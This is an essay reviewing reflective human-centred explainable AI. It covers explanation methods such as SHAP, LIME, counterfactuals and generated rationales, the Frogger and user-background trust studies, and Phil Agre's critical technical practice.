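# Reflective human-centred explainable AI and its critique of the field's assumptions

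## What explainable AI is and what the reflective approach asks of it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on explaining the outputs or actions of AI systems in ways people can understand. Human-centred XAI (HCXAI) starts from who needs an explanation, why, and in what setting. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a "reflective" version of HCXAI in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020). They wanted researchers to question their field's assumptions and pay attention to the values of both the designers and the users of AI systems. They thought the technical discussion had often overlooked the person receiving the explanation.

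AI needs explaining because of how people now build it. Instead of writing the rules a machine-learning model follows, they use a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A big model can contain billions of these numbers, and an engineer can print out every one and still have no idea why one customer got a loan and the next did not. This is why such models are called "black boxes". A company makes the problem worse when it keeps its model secret, but a model can be a black box even to the people who made it.

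Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, divide the remedies into two groups. Developers can choose a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the input. Or they can choose an opaque model, such as a deep neural network, and add a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for the model's output without making the model simpler. Opaque models often perform better and tend to need less manual work, but Liao and Varshney note that simple models can do about as well on well-structured data with meaningful features.

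### One loan refusal, explained three ways

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account who applies for a loan. The bank's automated system takes three inputs (her age, income and balance) and rejects her application. Suppose that the model estimates each applicant's chance of default, that the average estimate is 10 per cent and hers is 22 per cent, and that the bank refuses anyone above 15 per cent.

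A feature-importance explanation divides the 12-point gap between her estimate and the average among the three inputs. It might come out as balance +9, age +4, income −1. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to share out credit for a joint result. Start from the average estimate, feed in her age, income and balance one at a time, and note how far each one moves the estimate. Do this for all six possible orders and average the results. The shares always add up to the whole gap:

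share(age) + share(income) + share(balance) = her estimate − average estimate

With dozens of inputs, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the software samples them. Another method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the applicant, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients serve as the weights.

The applicant now knows that her balance counted most against her, but not whether a bigger balance would get her the loan, or how much bigger it would have to be. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) raise this objection in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, and add that an input can have a large weight without changing the decision. In the invented figures, age accounts for four points. If leaving her age out lowered the estimate from 22 to about 18, the bank would still refuse her. The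 three researchers argue that the weights explain a prediction, while the applicant is asking about a decision, which also depends on costs, benefits and a cut-off that somebody at the bank chose.

Counterfactual explanations address the decision directly by describing a change that would have reversed it. In the example from Günther and colleagues, the bank tells the applicant that her balance is too low and that she should raise it to $14,000 before she applies again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave the usual loan example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), where a customer refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. They describe searching for the "closest possible world", the smallest change that produces the outcome the person wants. If f(x) is the model's estimate for applicant x, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate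 exceeds t, a counterfactual is some x′ near x for which f(x′) ≤ t. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also require that no part of the change would have been enough by itself. One refusal can have several counterfactuals, and the nearest is not always the most useful, since an applicant may find it easier to save than to get a raise.

The applicant might plan to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and reapply at 34 with the money. Günther and colleagues point out that she would be assuming that more money never hurts and that the advice still holds once her age and income have changed. Neither has to be true of a complicated model, and she can't tell from the bank's message which sort of model she is dealing with. They propose printing the limits alongside the advice. For a decision tree they trained on German credit data, few people would guess that the advice to save 100 Deutschmarks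 holds only as long as the applicant opens no checking account, or that a change of job might invalidate it.

A rationale is a natural-language reason for an AI agent's action, worded the way a person might explain doing the same thing. A rationale for the loan decision might be, "I turned this one down because there isn't much in the account, and one bad month could mean a missed payment." Ehsan and Riedl generated rationales for a program that plays the arcade game *Frogger*. They trained a neural network on human players' comments about their own moves, so that it could translate the program's situation and action into English. Anyone can understand these rationales. The loan rationale sounds right because loan officers talk that way, but the loan model uses only three numbers, and none of them represents a bad month.

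XAI researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. The rationale is plausible but may not be faithful at all, whereas a printout of every multiplication inside a neural network would be entirely faithful but useless to the applicant. Ehsan and Riedl write that an explanation need not show precisely how a model works, and they acknowledge that their method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making to answer in real time. They also point out that people similarly offer sensible motives for their actions without access to the brain processes behind them.

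Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters. Most post-hoc methods, including SHAP and LIME, only approximate the model. Critics argue that an approximation will miss unusual cases or misdescribe the model, so developers should use an interpretable model from the start. Liao and Varshney answer that how accurate an explanation must be depends on what the person wants to do. Someone tracing a fault needs the actual chain of causes, but a rough rule may be enough for someone predicting what the system will do next. They also defend explanations learned from human ones, which might give a layperson some sense of whether a prediction is sound. This seems the weakest part of their case, because a generator that has learned to produce plausible reasons can produce them for bad decisions too. Liao and Varshney themselves hold developers responsible for telling people about the limits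 of approximate explanations.

### Explainable to whom?

Which of the three the bank should hand over depends on who is asking, and this is the central point of the 2020 paper. Every explanation is for someone, but the phrase "explainable AI" doesn't specify whom. Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a self-driving car, whose engineer and passenger may need different explanations. Suppose the car brakes hard on an empty road. The engineer wants to know which sensor reading triggered the braking and whether it will happen again, while the passenger mostly wants to know whether to get out. A full trace of the software would help the engineer, but even an improved trace would be no use to the passenger. Ehsan and Riedl put the "who" before the technical choices because it determines what an explanation has to contain, what data researchers can and should collect, and how best to put the reason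 into words.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) had already asked this question in the title of their paper, *Interpretable to Whom?*, and they credited earlier work for the insight. They distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, all of which appear in the loan example. Developers create the system, front-desk staff operate it, and senior staff set the policy that turns its output into a yes or a no. The applicant lives with the decision, past customers supplied the training data, and regulators may inspect the system. These people's interests can conflict. An applicant would like to know how to get a better score, and a counterfactual would tell her, but the lender may prefer not to give her one because it worries that she would use it to game the system.

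Once we consider the clerk, the policy and the regulator, explaining the model explains only part of the refusal. This wider view is called sociotechnical because it treats a technology and the people, organisations and practices around it as one system. The 15 per cent cut-off shows why this view is needed. Managers chose the cut-off and could change it, but it is not part of the model. An applicant who wants to contest her refusal might therefore do better to challenge the managers' choice than the model's calculation.

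In their 2020 paper, Ehsan and Riedl ask that a reflective HCXAI examine the field's implicit assumptions and practices, and that it be value-sensitive to both users and designers. This goes beyond the advice to "know your audience", which alone would have added little to the work of Tomsett and colleagues.

The reflective approach asks XAI researchers to examine their field's dominant narratives, the accounts of a problem that a field takes for granted and that determine which questions seem worth asking. Its proponents argue that one such narrative is the model-centred view, which treats explainability as a property of the model that comes from revealing how it works. They say the attention this work gets is "rightfully invested", but object that other questions go unasked. For example, designers commonly want an explanation to persuade the user to accept the machine's output. But no model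 is right every time, and in a task such as spotting fake news, healthy doubt may help the user more than confidence. A researcher who measures success by how many users agree with the system has assumed, without noticing, that more trust is better.

Ehsan and Riedl call for sensitivity to the values of designers as well as users, because the people who build a system have values of their own, many of them unconscious, which end up in the design. For example, a bank's developer who dislikes the thought of customers gaming the system may leave counterfactuals out of the interface. The developer may regard this as a technical choice while in fact deciding how much an applicant deserves to know. Nobody can debate that decision until someone notices it.

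### An outlook rather than a method

Reflective HCXAI does not set out a procedure. In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl thought a full treatise was premature, and they declined to rank one design tradition above another. Ehsan's 2021 article in The Gradient, *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, was blunter, calling reflective HCXAI "not a prescriptive framework" but "an ethos of design". He described it as always unfinished and likely to have blind spots he had missed.

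The reflective approach is hard to test because it is an ethos. It leads to no particular predictions, so no experiment can refute it. If a team adopts it and builds something useless, a defender can always reply that the team did not reflect well enough. Researchers can, however, test what the approach produces. Suppose a team questions an assumption, finds a need that others had overlooked, and builds a tool to meet it. Researchers can test whether the tool helps people, but it is harder to show that reflection was responsible, because a few rounds of plain user interviews might have revealed the same need. They would have to compare teams that used the reflective approach with teams that only interviewed users. Most philosophies of design are similarly hard to test, and people judge them by their track record.

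The approach's own supporters saw that it needed to be more specific. In *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, the proposal for a first workshop on the subject, Ehsan, Mara and colleagues asked for usable frameworks, concrete design guidelines and evaluation methods that would transfer between settings. They also observed that XAI as a whole, not just its human-centred strand, still had no agreed definition or agreed ways to evaluate it.

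### From expert systems to agents

The term XAI predates the models that made it famous. It goes back about half a century to expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. This kind of explanation took almost no extra work, but it was no longer available once training replaced hand-written rules.

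The reflective part has a separate origin. In his 1997 book *Computation and Human Experience*, the AI researcher Phil Agre proposed a critical technical practice, in which a technical field makes criticism of its own assumptions part of its technical work. In 2005, Sengers, Boehner and colleagues at Cornell University applied the idea to the study of how people use computers. Their paper, *Reflective Design*, defined reflection as bringing unconscious aspects of experience to awareness, so that people can make conscious choices about them. Agre had meant critical technical practice for designers stuck on a technical problem, but Sengers and colleagues wanted users to reflect as well, whether or not anyone was stuck. Ehsan and Riedl adopted the definition of reflection from *Reflective Design*.

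Research on explainable AI then grew rapidly. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, searched seven databases for the years 2016 to 2020 and found 221 articles. The causes they list for this growth include a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They read 64 papers closely, after excluding purely technical ones that did not discuss why anyone needs explanations. Even in this selection, few of the technical proposals considered social aspects, though many conceptual papers called for more attention to human understanding. This supports Ehsan and Riedl's picture of the field, but it also shows that many others were making the same complaint.

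In *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, a profile published by Ehsan's present employer, Northeastern University, Posner credits the 2020 paper with coining the name for this complaint, "human-centered XAI". A workshop followed in 2021 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and became a yearly event. In a sequel, *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argued that large language models had made opening the black box less and less realistic, especially for users who are not AI experts. The sixth workshop, at CHI 2026, turned to AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps, whereas older systems gave a single output. Its organisers admitted in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* that their own frameworks were struggling to keep up.

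## Experiments on how different people read AI explanations

Ehsan and Riedl had run three user studies, with 246 people in total, by the time they argued in 2020 that an explanation depends on who receives it. The studies used the arcade game *Frogger*, in which the player steers a frog through lanes of traffic and then across a river on floating logs. Ehsan and Riedl compared the project to photographing something at 16 by 16 pixels and later at 256 by 256, which shows details nobody had known to look for. They concede that their first picture of the user was very blurred because they did not yet have any explanations to show people.

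### Turning a move into a sentence

In phase 1, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, wanted to find out whether a neural network could produce believable reasons at all. The underlying game-playing method was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A common version, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and every action a. The number estimates how much future reward the program can expect if it takes that action. To play, the program looks up its current situation and picks the action with the highest value:

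chosen action = the a for which Q(s, a) is largest

If the values were 6.1 for up, 5.8 for right and −3.0 for left (invented figures), the frog would go up. A truthful explanation would be that "up" had the highest value, but a layperson would learn almost nothing from it.

The researchers therefore collected reasons from people. Twelve players on three continents talked aloud as they played, then matched transcripts of their remarks to their moves. This produced 225 pairs of an action and a rationale. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that could generate a similar remark for any situation in the game. The grammar gave them plenty of training sentences and a correct answer to check each new sentence against.

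They trained an encoder-decoder network, a design then common in translation software. The encoder converts a string of symbols describing the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards into a list of numbers. The decoder uses those numbers to write a sentence one word at a time. An attention mechanism lets it give some parts of the input more weight than others. According to the 2020 account, the network's input covered only a 7×7 window of squares around the frog, which was also all the playing program needed.

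To test the network, the researchers held back a fifth of the examples for each rule. They counted a sentence from the network as correct if the grammar sentence it most resembled came from the right rule. The network scored 78, 69 and 80 per cent on boards with obstacles in 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the squares, while always guessing the most common rule scored between 17 and 20 per cent. The network had learned which kind of remark suited which situation, but only from sentences produced by the researchers' own rules, which are tidier than real speech.

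Next, 53 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, imagined that they were trapped in a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that differed only in their captions. The rationale robot's captions came from the network, the action-only robot's captions announced each move ("I will move right"), and the number robot's captions showed only the program's numerical values. Each robot succeeded in one video and failed in another.

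Participants ranked the rationale robot most satisfying, the action-only robot second and the number robot last, and all the differences were statistically significant. They liked getting a reason, and many enjoyed the robot's company. One wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", though another complained that it "talks too much".

The rationale robot was compared only with a robot that gave no reasons and one that used no words, so participants might have preferred almost any reason given in words. The experiment also measured only satisfaction. Participants didn't have to predict the robot's next move or catch a mistake, and people can enjoy a robot's company without finding it any easier to understand.

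### The same move explained in two styles

For phase 2, described in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar and trained the network only on what players had said. They rebuilt *Frogger* so that it paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the player's reason for the move, and the player could correct the text immediately or during a replay at the end. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons.

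Suppose the frog has just moved right. The software writes out the board as a string of symbols for the cars, logs and other objects on it, then adds the frog's position, the move and the number of lives left. The encoder processes the string, and the decoder generates a sentence one word at a time, taking into account the words before it. The string does not include the Q-values that a playing program would use to choose its move, so the sentence is an estimate of what a human player would have said and may not be faithful to the program's decision.

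The researchers built two versions of the network. The focused-view version took the 7×7 window around the frog as input, while the complete-view version took the whole board. When training the complete-view version, they blanked out each square with a 20 per cent probability so that the network would learn to use every part of the board instead of relying on coincidences.

For the move to the right, the focused-view rationale was that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog had to go right to avoid them. The complete-view rationale began, "I moved right to be more centered", and added that this left more time to react to a car from either side, which is more like a plan than a response to immediate danger. The complete view was also clumsier, and one of its sentences about jumping between logs had "law" in place of "log", presumably because the speech software had misheard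 some of the players.

The researchers then ran a study with 128 people, half of whom saw rationales from the focused-view network and half from the complete-view network. Each person watched videos of five moves and saw three rationales for each move: one from their group's network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had agreed was the best human remark for that move. Participants rated how confident each rationale made them in the frog, how human it seemed, how well it justified the move and how much it helped them understand the move.

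Both versions easily beat the random remarks on all four ratings, but fell short of the best human remarks. The researchers called the random baseline low. It can produce a remark about logs when the frog is in the middle of traffic, so beating it shows only that the network's sentences were not nonsense. Of the two versions, complete-view rationales got higher ratings. People also rated the best human remarks lower when they appeared next to complete-view rationales, which suggests that people were comparing the three sentences rather than judging each one separately.

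Participants also had to explain their ratings in writing. From these answers Ehsan and colleagues drew five components of how people perceive a rationale:

| Component | What it means | Ratings it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | The rationale correctly describes relevant events in the game | Confidence, justification, understanding |
| Intelligibility | It is coherent and mostly free of errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
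| Awareness | It shows a grasp of the rules of the game world | Confidence, justification |
| Relatability | It gives the reason in a way the reader can identify with | Human-likeness, understanding |
| Strategic detail | It shows foresight and planning | Confidence, human-likeness |

Some of these components had opposite effects on different people. Some readers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought only a human could have written a sentence without errors. Careful planning seemed human to some and mechanical to others. A designer who polishes the sentences to make them more human will therefore succeed with only some readers.

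In the last *Frogger* study, 65 new people chose directly between the two styles. They preferred the complete view by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected but not wrong. Participants didn't know how the networks worked, but they described the difference much as the designers had intended. One wrote that the complete view considered "the entire picture".

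This shows how strongly wording affects what people believe about a machine. Both styles described the same moves, which the researchers had taken from human players. Yet one participant trusted the complete-view agent more because "it thinks about future steps", though the only evidence of that foresight was the sentence itself. Another preferred the complete view because it would help repair a robot's faulty reasoning, but it can only do so if the sentence describes the reasoning that went wrong.

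About a quarter of participants preferred the shorter style, some because they thought getting one step at a time would make a fault easier to find. The researchers could not tell whether these participants had anything in common, because they had recruited from the general public and treated it as one audience.

### Readers with and without an AI background

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students from an undergraduate AI course at a large American university with 83 Mechanical Turk workers, screened to make sure they knew nothing about programming or AI. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education. The researchers chose such different groups because the students might go on to build AI systems, while the crowd workers represented the people who would use them.

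The researchers reused the three robots from phase 1, now crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three ran the same Q-learning program and took the same steps. Participants saw each robot succeed once and fail once, then ranked the three on five dimensions: confidence in the robot, its intelligence, its understandability, its friendliness, and whether they would give it a second chance. The number robot's captions showed its Q-values, but the researchers did not tell participants what the numbers represented or which action each number belonged to.

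| Dimension | AI students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Rationale first, the other two level | Rationale and action-only level, numbers last |
| Friendliness | Rationale, action-only, numbers | Rationale, action-only, numbers |
| Intelligence | Rationale, numbers, action-only | No clear preference |
| Second chance | Rationale first, the other two level | Rationale and action-only level, numbers last |
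| Understandability | Rationale, action-only, numbers | Rationale and action-only level, numbers last |

"Level" here means the difference was not statistically significant. Across all participants, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the rationale robot as for the action-only robot, and 2.7 times as great for the action-only robot as for the number robot. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the rationale robot, but the odds of ranking the action-only robot higher were about twice as great among crowd workers as among students, and the odds of ranking the number robot higher were about twice as great among students as among crowd workers.

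The students found the number robot harder to understand than the action-only robot, yet they judged it more intelligent. In their written answers, they explained that the numbers suggested an algorithm was at work, and one wrote that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". Many also thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot, even when they admitted not knowing what the numbers meant.

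Students trusted the numbers because they expected to be able to make sense of them, while some crowd workers were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Other crowd workers associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity.

Ehsan and colleagues call this faith unwarranted. A Q-value shows how highly the program rates an action but not why, so it helps much less with debugging than the students imagined. A few students correctly worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, but most of those who admired the numbers did not.

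The criticism of trusting a robot because its captions contain numbers also applies to the rationale robot, which everyone liked. All three robots behaved identically, so their behaviour could not justify ranking one as more intelligent than another. The students still ranked the rationale robot as the most intelligent because of its fluent sentences, which had no guaranteed connection to its decisions. The researchers mostly present trust in numbers as a danger and trust in fluent sentences as a preference, although they do say that rationales would be no use for debugging.

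They also found that people used the captions in ways nobody had planned. Crowd workers valued the action-only robot because its words matched its movements, which reassured them that it was working properly. The researchers had included that robot's captions only as a baseline with no explanatory content. They suggest combining formats, such as a plain sentence that the user can expand to see the values behind it.

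The experiment has limits as evidence about the effects of AI background. Researchers could not randomly assign people to have taken an AI course, and students at a research university may differ from crowd workers in many ways that screening for age and education would miss, including how much they use AI. Participants had to rank the robots without ties, even if they saw no difference in intelligence. They also did not have to make any decisions using the explanations.

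The numbers in the space mission were also unusually unhelpful because they had no labels. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a test in which people saw labelled percentages for how certain two AI systems were. They rated the more certain system as more trustworthy, by a moderate to large margin (an effect size of about 0.7). The paper interprets this as a sign that people can adjust their trust sensibly in response to a number, at least somewhat. The problem in the space mission may therefore have been the missing labels more than the use of numbers.

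### Predicting understanding from personal traits

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI: The Rabbit Hole of Personalization?*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) doubted that personalising explanations would work, even if background affects how people read them. The paper appeared at CHI 2024, the same conference as *The Who in XAI*.

Their 149 participants, recruited online and aged from 18 to 67, pretended to work for a social media company with a new AI system that flagged toxic comments. Each had 20 minutes to check as many as they could of 100 comments. For every comment, the screen showed the system's verdict and the ten words that had influenced it most, with a bar chart of their weights, which the researchers calculated with LIME. One comment complained that "bastard" had been a perfectly good word for centuries but was no longer acceptable. LIME gave that word a weight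 of 0.83 towards "toxic", and no other word in the comment got more than 0.03. From this, a participant could tell that the system was reacting to the word and probably not to what the comment meant. Participants could then change the verdict, adjust the weights or add words that the system had overlooked.

The researchers measured eight characteristics: age, gender, experience with AI, and the "Big Five" personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with each characteristic when the others stay fixed, to predict four outcomes:

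- engagement, from what participants did to find and correct the system's mistakes;
- perceived understanding, from one question on a five-point scale;
- actual understanding, from a 12-question test worth 15 points;
- trust, from eight questions.

Few of the measured characteristics predicted any of the four outcomes, and experience with AI predicted none. Only age and openness were reliably linked to actual understanding, both negatively. Each extra year of age was associated with a test score about 0.055 points lower, so a 60-year-old would score about two points lower than a 20-year-old with the same personality. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for roughly 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

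The result for openness is hard to believe, since it implies that curious people understood the system less well. Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement error because they used a ten-question personality test that is known to measure openness poorly. The result for age is more plausible, but they point out that nobody yet knows what an explanation for older users should look like.

In the same experiment, perceived understanding had almost no correlation with actual understanding (0.01). People who felt that they understood the system did no better on the test than people who felt lost. Trust rose slightly with perceived understanding (a correlation of 0.20) but was unrelated to actual understanding (0.03). This is one experiment with one kind of explanation, and a single question is a crude measure of perceived understanding. Still, it is a good reason to be careful with any study that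 only asks people whether an explanation helped them, including all the *Frogger* studies.

### Do the two studies conflict?

*The Who in XAI* seems to show that an AI background matters, while the toxicity experiment seems to show that it does not. I think differences in whom the researchers recruited and what they measured explain most of the conflict. Nimmo and colleagues had almost no AI experts in their toxicity experiment. Participants rated their own AI experience at 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody went above 6, so the experiment cannot show what effect a lot of AI knowledge would have. *The Who in XAI* compared only people at the two ends of the range of AI experience.

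The experiments also differed in what they tested. Everyone in the toxicity experiment saw the same kind of explanation, so it could not show whether some people do better with text and others with numbers. The space mission experiment varied the explanations but collected only opinions and did not test understanding. People's backgrounds could well change which explanation they like without changing how much they learn from any given one.

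A trust score can also hide differences that written answers reveal. Suppose a student and a crowd worker both trust a robot because of its numbers, the student because they look usable and the crowd worker because they look mysterious. Both might give the robot four out of five, and a regression would show no effect of background. But to reduce their misplaced trust, a designer would have to teach the student how little a Q-value explains, and the crowd worker that an incomprehensible number can be meaningless.

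Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more similar than different, though they do not claim that all audiences are alike. They want researchers to concentrate on larger groups, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators, before worrying about personality. This fits Ehsan and Riedl's original example of the engineer and the passenger. The disagreement is about how finely to divide the audience, and the toxicity experiment is decent evidence against dividing lay users by personality or gender.

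To settle how a background in AI affects the way people read explanations, researchers would need to recruit people with all levels of AI experience, randomly assign them different kinds of explanation, and test what they understand and when they follow bad advice.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) comes closer to that design. Participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion, and could then switch. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, people without AI experience who saw a text explanation switched to the wrong answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people with experience. Of all the formats, bar charts misled the experienced group most often, at 59 per cent. This resembles the students' misplaced trust in numbers in *The Who in XAI*, but here people acted on that trust. The results also suggest that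 no single format is safest for everyone, since text misled experienced people least and inexperienced people most.

Other studies also found novices easier to impress than experts. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a simulated loan-approval task in which average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. The presence of an explanation influenced novices most, while experts' trust followed the quality of the system more closely. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), which tested explanations in a tool for people who do not program, novices again gave higher ratings and experts wanted more detail, but the difference in ratings could have been due to chance (p = 0.082). *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while an AI agent helped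 them analyse data. Experts broke up its plans and questioned its output, whereas novices pasted in what it gave them. This study concerned AI assistance in general, so it supports the pattern only indirectly.

Knowledge of the task may matter as much as knowledge of AI. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) groups people by how well they knew the problem that a large language model (LLM) had tried to solve. Those who could solve it checked the answer without help, and a summary of the model's reasoning did them no harm. For people who were somewhat familiar with the problem but not confident of solving it, the summary was the most harmful explanation, and a list of points for and against the answer worked best. People who had no idea how to solve it did better with any explanation than with none. A person with no AI background could belong to any of these groups,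 depending on the question.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) make the largest recent claim for plain-language explanations. They showed 128 people seven typical XAI charts, including SHAP and LIME plots, with and without text that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about each chart. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and both rose in all seven scenarios. Only 75 participants passed every attention check, but their results were much the same.

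The text improved understanding and trust more for people who rarely used XAI tools than for people who used them often. But it increased trust more for people who often used AI in everyday life than for people who seldom did. "AI background" therefore covers at least two kinds of experience, which a comparison of AI students with crowd workers cannot separate.

The gains are less impressive than they look. Truss and colleagues measured only how well people felt they understood the model, which was unrelated to actual understanding in the toxicity experiment. They also told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a chart that highlighted a suspected fault on a circuit board, the text reported that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which the chart alone did not show. This scenario produced the largest gain in perceived understanding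 and one of the two largest in trust. Some of the extra trust may be a reasonable response to the reported performance, or a response to promotional wording.

Reviews of the wider literature also find mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) hypothesises that many contradictions between XAI experiments come from differences in what participants knew. Most experiments recruit non-experts and report too little about their knowledge to check this. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 25 papers whose participants had different levels of knowledge or experience. In one, when explanations accompanied the AI's advice, the most experienced participants gained most and the least experienced lost most. Another found no significant difference between groups. Explanations may therefore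 sometimes harm the novices they are supposed to help, but the evidence is too mixed to treat this as a rule.

Personality still looks like a poor basis for personalising explanations. Nimmo and colleagues had suggested need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, as a more promising trait. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested it in a loan-decision task, where it did not seem to capture differences in accuracy, mental effort or which information people relied on.

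A system can also adapt to what people do instead of what they are like. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), an agent used a few practice tasks to learn about each participant, then chose among three kinds of explanation. When the agent balanced what participants liked with what helped them perform well, they followed bad advice less often than when it considered only their preferences or picked explanations at random. This is a problem for designers who would rely on the preference tallies from *Frogger*, because the explanation people prefer may make them easier to mislead.

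## Critical technical practice, the method the approach borrows

Ehsan and Riedl borrowed critical technical practice from Phil Agre, who developed it after years of trying to change AI from within. They used it to look for mistakes shared by everyone who designed a user study. Such a study can show which explanation people prefer, but it rarely reveals those mistakes.

In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) tells the story as autobiography. He started college young as a mathematics prodigy, moved into computing, and arrived at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory knowing little else. Halfway through his first year he realised this and took a year off to travel and read. He was also stuck in his research, because he needed an original thesis topic and every topic he tried led to a solution somebody had already published. When he studied how a program might learn a concept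 from examples, he kept arriving at the same piece of mathematics, a lattice that orders all the possible definitions of a concept. Philosophy didn't help at first, because he read every text as a description of a mechanism. Malik and Malik (2022), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, call this Agre's crisis of faith in his discipline.

### How planning became hard to question

AI researchers at the time explained action in terms of planning. A plan was a data structure much like a computer program, a list of steps that an agent assembled mentally before acting. Agre traces the idea to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who held that all plans are hierarchical. For example, a morning might consist of dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, each of which divides into smaller activities, down to elementary movements.

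Agre objected to how researchers used the word "plan". When they built a system, it meant a particular data structure, but when they described people, it meant any order in behaviour. Anyone who denied that people act by running stored programs therefore seemed to be making the absurd claim that behaviour has no order. Agre thought "knowledge" and "model" had become just as loose. This looseness helped researchers reuse a story-telling technique in medical diagnosis, which made their methods look widely applicable, but Agre did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

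Suppose a researcher wants a robot to do the washing-up. A planning program takes a description of the kitchen, works out a sequence of actions that will clean the dishes, and carries it out. Then a fork slides into the waste disposal unit, which the description left out. The researcher adds the unit to the description, or writes a routine for repairing broken plans, and publishes a better planner. Each repair is sensible, but nobody has a reason to ask whether people wash up by following plans, because each failure looks like a fault in one program. According to Agre, AI researchers expected any given mechanism to fail eventually and valued the failure as a guide to building the next one. Their commitment was to the method of building mechanisms, which no single failure could discredit.

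The assumption was harder to notice because early researchers favoured test problems such as logical proofs and puzzles, where a description can include everything that matters. A formula in someone's head is much the same as a formula on paper, but a physical object such as a fork differs from its description because it can, for example, fall down a drain.

Agre's fellow student David Chapman used mathematics to challenge planning. *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (Nautilus, 2016) credits him with showing that no feasible, general method would let an AI plan for all contingencies. A planning researcher could accept this and look for methods that work most of the time, but Agre wanted to know why anyone had started from planning at all.

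### From the kitchen sink to a video game

Ehsan and Riedl describe critical technical practice in four steps:

1. Identify the core metaphors and assumptions of the field.
2. Notice what they push to the margin.
3. Bring that to the centre.
4. Build technology that embodies it.

Their list closely follows a summary that Sengers and colleagues wrote in 2005. Agre's chapter has no such list, and his own route was much less orderly.

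Agre needed outside help even with the first step. Two critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman, led him to the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who both wrote about ordinary activity. He could not understand their ideas until he stopped translating them into specifications for a machine. He then took from Michel Foucault the suggestion that when two schools of thought are in conflict, one can ask what they share instead of choosing between them. Agre tried this on behaviourism, which had excluded talk of the mind from psychology, and on the mentalist psychology that replaced it and gave AI its picture of thinking. He came to see planning as the product of a particular history, which meant that researchers could have started from a different idea.

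For the second step, he used notebooks. He set out to collect real examples of planning, so he wrote down incidents from his day, such as washing dishes or taking out the rubbish, in as much detail as he could remember. He and Chapman invented names for whatever seemed technically interesting. They called small recurring troubles "hassles", such as cutlery sliding towards the disposal unit. Once he had the word, he noticed hassles everywhere, and writing them down raised questions he had not been looking for. After a couple of years, he concluded that AI should start from routine dealings with a familiar world rather than from problem-solving inside the mind.

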